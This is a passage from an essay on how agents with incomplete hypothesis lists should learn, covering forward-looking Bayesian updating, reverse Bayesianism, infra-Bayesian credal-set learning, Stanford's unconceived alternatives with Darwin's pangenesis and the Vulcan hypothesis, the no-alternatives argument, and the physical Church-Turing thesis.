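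Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to give new hypotheses no credit for old data. Their "forward-looking" agent also takes priors from a catch-all with a definite share, but it sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability it gave those data itself, which is the product of its past forecasts. A new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior equal to its prior. In the example, the twentieth newcomer now starts with a posterior of about one part in two million and hardly affects the forecast. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, this agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This holds for any rule that determines which hypotheses people propose in response to which data.

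The forward-looking rule also holds back true hypotheses that arrive late, because the agent can't tell them from hypotheses that someone fitted to the data. When the coin agent adds the fair coin after 100 tosses with a prior of 0.05, the rule leaves its probability at about 0.05 instead of raising it to 0.46. The fair-coin hypothesis then needs about 142 more tosses, on average, to become as probable as the 0.6 hypothesis, instead of about 8. Scientific theories often get much of their support from facts that people already knew. Wenmackers and Romeijn's retroactive calculation counts this support, but the forward-looking rule discards it along with the spurious kind. That loss seems acceptable where new data are plentiful, but serious where they are scarce.

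The proof covers only forecasts of the next outcome, though Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the agent's opinions about the whole future also converge. They don't address where new hypotheses come from or when an agent should accept them, but they note that a real inquirer normally looks for a new hypothesis only when the current ones fit badly. A check like Gelman and Shalizi's could detect a bad fit, but it is an open question how to combine such a check with the forward-looking rule and how this would affect the guarantee of convergence.

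### Should old opinions keep their proportions?

Economists have studied a similar problem under the name of growing awareness. Their agent discovers a possibility that it had never considered, and the question is what should happen to its existing probabilities. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they call reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, if π₀ gives the agent's probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards, then for any two events E and F that the agent already knew about,

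π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F).

The name comes from a symmetry with Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule keeps the ratios among the remaining possibilities when evidence rules some out, and this rule does the same for the existing possibilities when new ones are added. For example, if you think the next marble from a bag is twice as likely to be red as blue, and then learn that some marbles are green, you should still think red is twice as likely as blue. The coin agent in an earlier section followed this rule when it added 0.5 to its list.

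Halpern and Piermont (2020) reject this as a general rule in *Dynamic Awareness*. Their agents can reason about their own awareness, so a discovery also teaches them something about how much they had been missing. Suppose you thought it was four times as likely that you knew every colour in the bag as that you didn't. The green marble shows that you didn't, so this ratio can't stay at four to one. In their model, a discovery can reduce an agent's uncertainty, but it can also increase it, because the agent may not know how to interpret the new idea.

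*Unforeseen Evidence* offers a way to reconcile the two views by dividing the change into an expansion, which keeps the old ratios, and then ordinary conditioning on whatever the agent learned at the same time. An agent can follow reverse Bayesianism in the first step and still end up with different ratios after the second. This seems the right way to divide the problem, but it makes the rule less informative in practice. Discoveries usually come with evidence, so someone who sees only the agent's beliefs before and after may be unable to tell whether the agent followed the rule.

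The rule also leaves open how much probability the new possibility should get. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes later work by Karni and Vierø on agents who are aware that they may be unaware of something, and so can have beliefs about future discoveries. An agent that always keeps the old ratios may still fail to learn. The silent agent preserves them every time it multiplies its old probabilities by 1 − p, yet a stream of bad proposals can make its forecasts wrong forever.

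### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Expanding the list helps only if someone eventually proposes the true process, which may be too complicated for anyone to state. An agent can instead use hypotheses that describe only some features of the process and leave the rest unspecified.

Such a hypothesis can be a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that contains its own boundary and every average of its members. An example is the set of all coin biases from 0.6 to 0.8, including both ends. The agent gives no weights to the members of the set, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same biases weights them equally and assumes that the coin has one fixed bias. The credal hypothesis allows the chance of heads to change on every toss, for any reason, as long as it stays between 0.6 and 0.8.

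Suppose the chance of heads moves around within this range, following a rule that the agent can't represent. The credal hypothesis is then true of the process, although no single bias matches it. The agent can also use the hypothesis to make decisions. Suppose that on each toss it can bet £1 at even odds on heads or tails, or sit out. A bet on heads gains 20p on average if the chance of heads is 0.6 and 60p if it is 0.8, and a bet on tails loses the same amounts. If the agent judges each option by its worst case, heads is worth 20p, tails −60p and sitting out nothing, so it bets on heads. It will gain at least 20p per toss on average without ever learning the rule.

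In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, an agent judges options by their worst case, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). This rule can be too cautious. If a bet on heads won 50p or lost £1, it would lose 10p on average at a 0.6 chance of heads and gain 20p at 0.8. The agent would decline the bet because the chance might be 0.6, even if it were nearly always 0.8.

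This caution is useful when the agent faces an opponent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a powerful predictor, Omega, who has two yes-or-no questions. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks him one of the questions and offers a bet that pays $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses him $1 if he doesn't. The bet looks slightly favourable to Bob, but Omega foresees how he would answer each question and, if he would get either wrong, asks one of those. Bob therefore wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which happens with probability 1/4, and he loses about 48 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set includes every way that Omega might choose the question refuses to bet, because either answer loses money on average in the worst case.

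The essay presents this as a failure of Bayesianism, and says that Bob can avoid it only by adopting an odd view of causation, in which his answers affect the true ones. But it seems that Bob could also suppose that his answers affect which question Omega asks, which is what actually happens. So the example is better evidence that leaving out a possibility is dangerous than that no Bayesian could include it. The advantage of the credal set is that it covers Omega's strategy even if the agent hasn't identified it.

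### What an agent can learn with partial hypotheses

So far the agent has had a single credal hypothesis, but a learning agent has many and doesn't know which are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every action, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in the set for the action taken. Several hypotheses can be true at once. Their example is a household robot, which might describe how objects move with ordinary probabilities but use a wider set for what people do.

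Regret here is defined differently from in earlier sections. Each hypothesis guarantees a reward per round, which is the worst-case value of the action with the best worst case. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected total reward falls short of that guarantee times the number of rounds. An agent with low regret against all its hypotheses therefore does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. In the betting example, the ranges 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8 are both true. The wider range guarantees nothing, but the narrower one guarantees 20p per toss, so the agent can count on earning close to 20p per toss.

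*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) had already given a learning method with an upper bound on this regret for one family of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy improved that bound and found a general condition for when the regret per round shrinks to zero at least as fast as some negative power of the number of rounds. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, and their method may need too much computation to be practical.

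Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an efficient algorithm for one case. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and both balls may have many dimensions. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and its regret grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. They also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can solve them.

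In a simpler version of the method, the agent keeps a record of which combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst case according to this record, repeats it for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the record, the agent widens the record to include it. The record starts out too narrow, so the agent is optimistic at first and becomes more cautious only when outcomes surprise it. It may never learn everything that the true hypothesis allows, but it loses nothing by not knowing about outcomes that the environment never produces.

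An agent that acts can't rely on the agnostic guarantees from an earlier section, which don't require a true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak explain that such guarantees are much harder to obtain for tasks other than predicting labels. An agent that sees only the results of its own actions can compete with the best of a few strategies, but its regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies. With infinitely many, there may be no guarantee.

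Infra-Bayesian learning still requires a true hypothesis, but it need not be complete. An agent can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible outcome of the best action. Narrower hypotheses guarantee more but are more likely to be false. The agent therefore needs a hypothesis that is true and narrow enough to be useful, and none of the theorems ensures that it has one.

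Even when the agent has a true hypothesis, the guarantee may be weak, because it compares the agent with the worst case. Suppose that the coin's chance of heads is 0.8 on every toss, and that the narrowest true hypothesis on the agent's list is the range from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent that bet on heads every time would gain 60p per toss. One that sat out two tosses in three would gain only 20p per toss on average, but that matches the worst case under the hypothesis, so it would have no regret. Good luck that none of the agent's hypotheses explain can hide bad decisions in this way. A sensible algorithm would have no reason to sit out, but the regret limit alone doesn't rule it out. To prevent such behaviour, the agent would need hypotheses detailed enough to account for most of what goes well, and it is unclear whether an agent much smaller than its world could hold enough of them.

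## Does the history of science show that true theories go unconceived?

Whether an agent's hypotheses include a true one depends partly on how good the agent is at thinking of hypotheses. Scientists have been proposing hypotheses for centuries, and they often know in hindsight what their predecessors failed to think of. Philosophers of science disagree about how much that record should worry scientists today.

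### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen (1989) objects that scientists can compare only the theories that someone has proposed, and the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who believes the winner must already believe that the truth is probably among the candidates. If a scientist thinks there is a 40% chance that one of five theories is true, she can't assign the best one a probability above 40%, even if it explains the evidence far better than the other four.

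Van Fraassen considers the reply that people have a gift for thinking of the right theories, perhaps because evolution fitted our minds to the world. He answers that natural selection favored survival in the past, which is no reason to expect our new theories to be true. Another reply is that scientists have to choose some theory to work with. But a scientist can bet her career on a theory without believing it, just as a walker who will almost certainly die of cold if she stays put may jump a crevasse while expecting to fall in.

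Van Fraassen also gives a more ambitious argument. Many theories that nobody has formulated would explain the evidence as well as our best one, and most of them must be false. If we know nothing else that sets our theory apart, we should think it very probably false too. He says he thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, and offers it only as a criticism of inference to the best explanation on its own terms.

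Stathis Psillos replied in 1996 that the theories scientists already accept rule out most of the possibilities, so the few that remain may well include the truth. For example, doctors who meet a new infection already know that microbes cause infections, so they can begin with a short list of kinds of microbe.

Van Fraassen and three co-authors replied in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). They point out that accepted theories can narrow the search in this way only if they are at least roughly true, and that the best-known arguments that they are roughly true are themselves inferences to the best explanation. They add that anyone who believes the best theory on the list has to give a reason for thinking that the truth is there, and that van Fraassen doesn't have to show that it is probably missing.

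Their answer works against a general defence of inference to the best explanation, but it is weaker in cases like the doctors', because people can see microbes through a microscope. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, accepts part of van Fraassen's point and changes the rule so that scientists may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which usually happens late in an inquiry. The dispute then depends on whether scientists are good at knowing what they have overlooked.

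### Stanford's evidence from heredity

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that true theories go unconceived. He says that scientists in many fields have repeatedly settled on a theory because they had ruled out its rivals, while failing to think of another theory that the same evidence supported equally well. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, he counts only alternatives that later scientists accepted, which excludes contrived theories. He infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking such alternatives too.

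According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, today's successful theories are probably false because so many past ones were. Its critics can answer that today's theories are more successful than the old ones. Stanford's argument is instead about the people who think of theories, and he sees no reason to believe they have become more imaginative. He thinks the danger of missing the true theory is greatest for things far from ordinary perception, such as the very small or the very distant past.

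His most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and direct growth in the offspring. This theory, pangenesis, explained why children resemble their parents, how a salamander can regrow a leg and why a trait can reappear after several generations. Darwin took the parent's body to be the cause of the child's, and didn't consider that the two might instead resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material. He didn't grasp this idea even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory of that kind. Galton and August Weismann, Stanford's other two subjects, also failed to conceive of some alternatives. None of the three thought of gene regulation, in which cells with the same genes differ because different genes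 are active.

Beyond these cases, Stanford lists eight successions of theories, in fields including chemistry, heat, light and disease. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects that this sample is small and not random. Stanford picked fields in which scientists had replaced their theories, so his list can't be used to estimate how often a well-supported theory has an unconceived rival. That criticism seems right. The list does show that such failures have happened in very different sciences, which is enough to make van Fraassen's question practical, but it doesn't justify assigning a probability to any particular theory. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* goes further and denies that there is historical evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular fields. But it concedes that realists, who believe that our best theories are roughly true, still need evidence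 that there are none.

In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl dispute the main case. Darwin was privately confident of pangenesis, but other biologists weren't. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it explained more than any earlier theory, but complained that no one had shown that gemmules exist. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed the unknowns it relied on. Novick and Scholl say that these critics were applying an old standard, the vera causa ("true cause") ideal, which requires separate evidence that a cause exists and can produce the effect before you use it to explain something. Later biologists met this standard by experiment when they traced heredity to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

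This is a defense against the charge that the biologists believed too readily, but a person can reject pangenesis for lack of evidence without thinking of the right theory.

### A planet that was not there

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found an excess of about 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). According to *The Mercury Puzzle*, Simon Newcomb revised the figure to 42.95 in 1882, and the modern value is 42.98. Koberlein calculates in *Small Changes* that Mercury reaches its perihelion only about half a second later on each orbit than Newton's theory predicts.

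Le Verrier had already dealt with a similar problem when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. In 1846 his calculations led astronomers to Neptune, the unseen planet responsible. For Mercury, he proposed another unseen planet close to the Sun, or a belt of small ones. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported seeing such a planet. The University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury* relates that Le Verrier visited him, was convinced, and got him the Légion d'honneur in 1860. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, and Le Verrier still believed in it when he died in 1877.

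Vulcan does not exist. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra advance from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. For each orbit it is

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)] radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no free number to adjust, whereas Le Verrier could choose Vulcan's mass and distance to fit.

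No astronomer in 1860 considered general relativity, and it is hard to see how one could have. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in an 1854 lecture, but it was not published until 1868, and Einstein also needed his own 1905 theory of space and time. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, argue that the strength of Stanford's argument depends on whether scientists at the time could have conceived of the theory they missed. Darwin could have described shared hereditary material in terms he already used, whereas general relativity needed new concepts, though humans were evidently capable of developing them.

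Astronomers could, however, have stated a vaguer hypothesis, that gravity doesn't weaken exactly with the square of distance. Alexis Clairaut had suggested something similar in 1747 to explain the Moon's motion. In 1894 Asaph Hall calculated that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for Mercury's orbit. Hall correctly suspected the law of gravity, though his replacement formula was wrong.

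### What "none of these" deserved in 1860

By 1860, three famous conflicts between Newton's theory and observation had been resolved without changing the theory. Clairaut found that his own approximations had caused the trouble with the Moon, Pierre-Simon Laplace explained irregularities in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn by their pull on each other, and irregularities in the motion of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune. An astronomer who applied Laplace's rule of succession to these three cases, as in the coin example, would have estimated a 1 in 5 chance that the theory was at fault in the next conflict.

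An astronomer who considered physical science more widely might have been less confident. In the previous hundred years, scientists had given up phlogiston, Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Three replacements out of three give a 4 in 5 chance that Newton's theory of gravity would also be replaced one day. The two figures are compatible, since a theory can be wrong somewhere without that error causing the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But both samples are tiny and easy to choose selectively, which is Mizrahi's complaint about Stanford's list. A probability of about 10% to 30% for "none of these" seems defensible, but one close to zero does not.

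Suppose the astronomer gives a probability of 0.7 to a planet, 0.1 to the other known options together (such as a belt of small bodies or a slightly flattened Sun) and 0.2 to "none of these". Astronomers then search for the planet three times and find nothing. If the planet exists, each search had an even chance of finding it. The planet's probability falls to 0.23, the other known options rise to 0.26 and "none of these" rises to 0.52.

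Usually an agent can't update a catch-all in this way, because it doesn't know how probable the data are if the catch-all is true. Here it knows roughly, because if there is no planet, a search will find none (apart from false sightings like Lescarbault's), whatever the true explanation is. So an astronomer could have become fairly sure by 1900 that the answer was missing from the list, but couldn't have learned from the failed searches what to add.

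### Wider searches and surviving parts

Some of Stanford's critics argue that modern science is less likely to overlook a serious alternative, because far more people now look for one. Ludwig Fahrbach has estimated that scientists had abandoned every theory on a well-known list of discarded theories by a century ago, when only about 5% of all scientific work to date had been done. Today's theories have faced much more scrutiny. Stanford replied in 2015 that the way modern science is organized discourages unorthodox theories, so scientific communities may now be worse at producing them. Publication counts can't settle this, because they measure how much work scientists do, not how varied their theories are. Many people looked for Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, but more observers with better telescopes would not have found general relativity, which explained the orbit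 without a new planet.

Another reply accepts that theories are replaced but holds that their successful parts survive. Chakravartty (2008) argues that if this answers the pessimistic induction, it also answers Stanford, because an unconceived theory would keep whatever was right in the present one. For example, the pull of the other planets moves Mercury's perihelion by about 530 arcseconds a century. General relativity leaves that figure almost unchanged, so an astronomer who believed only in these planetary effects would have been right.

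It is hard to know in advance which parts of a theory will survive. Le Verrier used the same law and the same kind of reasoning to find Neptune and to predict Vulcan. The vera causa ideal offers some guidance, since astronomers could see Neptune but couldn't reliably see Vulcan, but it applies less easily to laws than to objects. In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, Magnus (2009) also defends Stanford against Chakravartty, arguing that unconceived alternatives help explain why science fails when it does, while the pessimistic induction only records that it has failed.

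### When nobody can find a rival

Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because long searches have produced no alternative. Many were confident of the Higgs mechanism for this reason before experiments found the Higgs particle in 2012. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, show how the failure to find an alternative can count as evidence for a theory.

They suppose that there is some unknown number of alternatives that would meet the same theoretical requirements and fit the existing data. The more alternatives there are, the more likely scientists are to have found one, and the less likely it is that the theory they did find is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Failure to find a rival therefore makes a small number of alternatives more probable, which in turn supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues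 prove that the theory's probability must rise, as long as three further conditions hold:

- Given the number of alternatives, the failure carries no other information about whether the theory is adequate.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is.
- The scientists are not already certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

An unsuccessful search for alternatives raises a theory's probability more when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose physicists think their theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or four. If it has none, it is adequate, and if it has four, each of the five theories is equally likely to be the adequate one, so the theory starts with a probability of 0.6. On an easy problem, where a search would have an 80% chance of finding a rival if there were four, an unsuccessful search raises this to 0.87. On a hard problem,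 where the chance is only 10%, it rises to 0.62.

If the physicists think that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, the theory's probability rises to 0.72. But the probability that the problem is hard rises proportionally more, from 0.50 to 0.61. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be better evidence that the problem is too difficult for present-day science than that the theory is adequate. They also treat theories with identical predictions as one theory, so the argument can't show that a theory is true.

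Proponents of the no-alternatives argument suggest estimating how many alternatives a theory has by looking at similar theories in the same field. If many of those correctly predicted new observations, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may hold for the new theory. Tushar Menon has objected that the argument gives significant support only if the prior for the number of alternatives is implausible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. Philosophers have since applied the argument to the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, and *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) names unconceived alternatives as its obvious weak point.

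By 1860, Newtonian astronomy had gone more than a century without a serious rival and had recently predicted a new planet, yet its theory of gravity was not empirically adequate. This suggests that a field's past success is poor evidence that its problems are easy, because a field can succeed for a long time on problems that its existing concepts can solve. However, one such case can't refute an argument that only claims to raise a probability.

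## Does nature contain processes that no computer could describe?

A computer can calculate what general relativity predicts for Mercury, so even in 1860 an agent that considered every computable process would have had the right account of Mercury's orbit among its hypotheses. As an earlier section explained, one prior can cover all computable processes. If every process in nature is computable, that prior includes them all, at least in principle.

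Sterkenburg points out that this "if" is an assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate. It is reasonable to suppose that forecasting methods are computable, because people have to carry them out. That reason doesn't apply to nature, and Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature wasn't bound by the same restrictions as statisticians.

### What the physical Church-Turing thesis claims

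In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise account of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Their accounts turned out to be equivalent, and the claim that a Turing machine can do any such calculation became known as the Church-Turing thesis. This thesis covers only human calculation, but the physical Church-Turing thesis extends it to nature, including planets and atoms.

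The physicist David Deutsch gave a well-known version of the Church-Turing principle in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computer operating by "finite means" can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite resources could produce. A computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be finitely described. A simulation is perfect if no experiment could distinguish its outputs from those of the real system, even statistically.

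A Turing machine can't meet this standard in classical physics, because a classical particle has uncountably many possible positions and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer could meet it for real systems. Yet such a computer can't calculate any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

An agent that makes forecasts needs good approximations, not perfect simulations. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three theses that allow for this:

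- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy you specify.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can also answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its entire future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. A forecasting agent needs the bold thesis to be true, if simulating a random system means calculating its probabilities. Copeland and Shagrir regard all three as open empirical questions. Some learning theorists assume such a thesis. Papazov and Flammarion, for example, assume a version that also limits running time, which lets them extend their results from Turing machines to every physically possible computer.

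General relativity poses an unusual challenge to the modest thesis. István Németi and his colleagues imagine a computer that runs a program on Earth while an observer flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches the hole, the clock on Earth runs faster and faster relative to the observer's own, so the computer can run forever within a finite time for the observer. If the program halts, the computer sends a signal. An observer who has received no signal by the end of that time knows that the program never halts, which no Turing machine can determine in general. But the computer would need unlimited memory, and the signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the receiver. If people could build such a machine, agents could also use it to make forecasts, so their hypotheses could include processes that no Turing machine can compute. Putnam's argument would then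 apply again at this higher level.

### Random sequences and uncomputable laws

Copeland and Shagrir count genuine randomness as a possible counterexample to the bold thesis. Any particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero. Only countably many sequences are computable, so their total probability is also zero. So a fair coin tossed forever will, with probability one, produce a sequence that no computer program could print.

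A sequence of fair coin tosses is no obstacle to an agent, because the law behind it is computable. The law gives any particular string of n tosses probability 2^(−n), and nobody limited to past tosses could forecast better than an agent that knows it. Chance alone therefore doesn't make a natural process uncomputable, since the probabilities themselves would have to be uncomputable.

Even an uncomputable law can be easy to forecast. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number whose digits no computer can calculate, so that no computable process is the true one. Laplace's rule of succession is still computable, and its forecasts approach any constant bias. An agent that mixes all computable processes has bounded regret against Laplace's rule, so its average excess loss per toss tends to zero.

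Other uncomputable laws would defeat the agent completely. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number that is the probability that a universal machine will halt when fed with coin flips. Suppose a device prints this number's binary digits one by one. Each digit is fixed in advance, so an agent that knew the law would lose nothing. But any computable predictor's total loss can fall only a limited amount below that of always saying "fifty-fifty". An agent that considered only computable processes would do no better than to treat the device as a fair coin, and would lose about 0.69 nats per digit forever. Checks like Gelman and Shalizi's would give it no lasting reason for suspicion, because no computable betting strategy could make unlimited money against a fair-coin forecast. Deutsch sees nothing paradoxical in such a physical quantity, and notes that the early digits of a single physical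 constant could encode the answers to mathematical questions that no algorithm can settle.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a more familiar candidate in the wave equation, which describes how sound travels through air, among other things. They proved that a wave with computable starting values can have an uncomputable height at certain computable times and places, as Boche and Pohl state the result in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022).

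This is possible because a curve can have a computable height and an uncomputable slope. To build one, number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If program k halts after s steps, add the ripple

2^(−k) × 2^(−s) × sin(2^s × (r − 1))

to the wave's starting height near r = 1, where r is the distance from some centre. If the program never halts, add nothing. A computer can find the total height to within a trillionth by running the first 40 programs for 40 steps each, since all the other ripples together are lower than that. But at r = 1 each ripple has a slope of 2^(−k), however long its program ran. The binary digits of the total slope there record which programs halt, so no computer can calculate them all.

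The wave equation then turns this slope into a height. Suppose the wave starts at rest, travels one unit of distance per unit of time, and has a starting height f(r) that depends only on the distance from the centre. The height at the centre at time t is

f(t) + t × f′(t),

where f′ is the slope. At time 1 the first term is zero, because every ripple is zero at r = 1. The height at the centre is therefore exactly the uncomputable slope.

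The example needs a perfectly continuous medium. If distances are in metres, a program that halts after 100 steps contributes a ripple with a wavelength of about 5 × 10^(−30) metres, far smaller than an atom, and programs that take much longer to halt contribute even shorter ones. Air can't carry such ripples because it consists of molecules. Copeland and Shagrir report that Itamar Pitowsky also doubted that such a complicated starting state would ever arise naturally, but still thought the theorem showed that physical processes needn't preserve computability.

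An experimenter couldn't use the wave to learn which programs halt, either. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers several ways to try. The experimenter can't prepare the exact starting wave, because finite measurements can guarantee only finitely many of its properties. The experimenter could prepare a series of waves whose starting heights match the ideal ones more and more closely, but the results at time 1 might not approach the ideal result, since a ripple too low to measure can still be steep. The results would converge if the slopes matched too, but the experimenter would have to know the slopes beforehand, and no computer can calculate them.

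Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2011) that a genuine counterexample must let a finite observer obtain the values of an uncomputable function. The wave doesn't meet that condition. If such a wave existed, an agent would still have trouble forecasting it and might get no warning. Boche and Pohl prove that no program can reliably detect from the starting state that the solution will be uncomputable.

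Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites John Baez's 1983 proof that in quantum mechanics the motion of any number of particles under electrical forces is computable. Weihrauch mentions a similar result by Ning Zhong for a single particle. In these cases, a small difference between two starting states, measured by an average over all of space, stays small as the states evolve. But the general rules of quantum theory don't guarantee computability. They would also allow a law that reads a number i from the system's own state and flips a bit if program number i halts, and no computer could simulate that law for every i.

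### Questions about an infinite future

The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy level to the next. Physicists call a material gapped if it has a definite next level, and gapless if the levels above the lowest form a continuum. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a material is gapped from a description of the forces between neighbouring atoms. They designed forces that make the gap depend on whether a given Turing machine halts, so such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

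Their proof concerns an infinite, perfectly regular sheet of atoms, and they admit that its forces are highly artificial. It is also unclear whether the problem remains undecidable for atoms with a realistically small number of states. A computer can calculate the energy levels of any finite sheet as accurately as you like, so it could predict the result of an experiment on a real sample. A sheet might look gapless at every size tested and become gapped at some larger size, which no algorithm can work out in general.

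This result challenges only the super-bold thesis. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that a Turing machine might simulate every physical process involved and still be unable to answer some questions about those processes. Even with an ordinary computer, you can follow every step without being able to tell whether it will ever stop. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls such uncomputability routine, because it arises in any physical theory that lets someone build a Turing machine, even out of colliding billiard balls.

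An agent that knew the true law of such a material could forecast every measurement on it. It could fail only to work out some of the law's consequences for samples of unlimited size or over unlimited time. If the agent is a computer, it might therefore be unable to calculate some of its own beliefs about the whole future, even if the true law is among its hypotheses.

### Why finite data cannot settle the question

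No finite set of observations could refute the claim that nature is computable. For any finite record of 0s and 1s, some program prints that record and then prints 0s forever. Any measurement with a finite number of decimal places can be written in 0s and 1s, so this covers every experiment. Observations can't prove the claim either, because an uncomputable process that produces the same record and then the digits of Chaitin's number would fit them equally well.

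Deutsch agrees that no experiment could test his principle directly, but he thinks evidence for another theory can still count against it. Suppose a theory implied that some device could determine whether any program halts. An ordinary computer could check the device by running programs. If a program halted after the device had indicated that it never would, the theory would be false. If the theory passed all such tests and made other successful predictions, Deutsch would consider his principle refuted.

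An agent that considered only computable processes could never accept the theory that the device solves the halting problem. It could always explain the device's answers so far by supposing that the device runs each program only up to some long, fixed time limit. Each time the device correctly identified a program that halts only after that limit, the agent would have to suppose a longer one. A physicist might reasonably prefer the theory that the device solves the halting problem, which is easy to state even though no computer can calculate everything it implies.

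A program that fits the past may also be useless for predicting the future. For each of the 1,024 ways a 100-digit binary record could continue for ten more digits, some program prints the record and then that continuation. The agent needs its prior to choose among these programs. If the prior favours short programs, as Solomonoff's does, the agent's regret against an ℓ-bit program is at most 0.69 × ℓ nats. A program that contains an n-digit record usually has at least about n bits, so this bound is no better than the 0.69 × n nats an agent would lose by always giving each digit a probability of one half. The bound is useful only if some program much shorter than the record predicts it well.

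So even if nature is computable, an agent may be unable to predict it. If the shortest program for a process had a billion bits, the regret bound would be about 693 million nats, and someone who guessed at random would stay within that for the first billion digits. The coin with an uncomputable bias, by contrast, is easy to predict. For forecasting, it seems to matter less whether nature is computable than whether some reasonably short program comes close to it. (Whether a person could understand that program is another matter.)

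### A learning problem that set theory leaves open

Shai Ben-David and colleagues found a different kind of limit in 2019. Bang and Cho (2026), in *Physics-Aware Learnability*, explain it and argue that it doesn't apply to physical learners. The limit concerns a learning problem in which an unknown distribution gives all its probability to finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees a few random draws and must name a finite set of numbers that, at least two thirds of the time, has at least two thirds of the probability. The same number of draws has to be enough for every such distribution.

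If the draws were whole numbers from 1 upwards, the learner could name every number up to the largest it had seen. Three draws would be enough, because the learner fails only if all three are too low, and the chance of that is below (2/3)^3, or about 0.30. This rule doesn't work for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any number the learner might see, and its set has to be finite.

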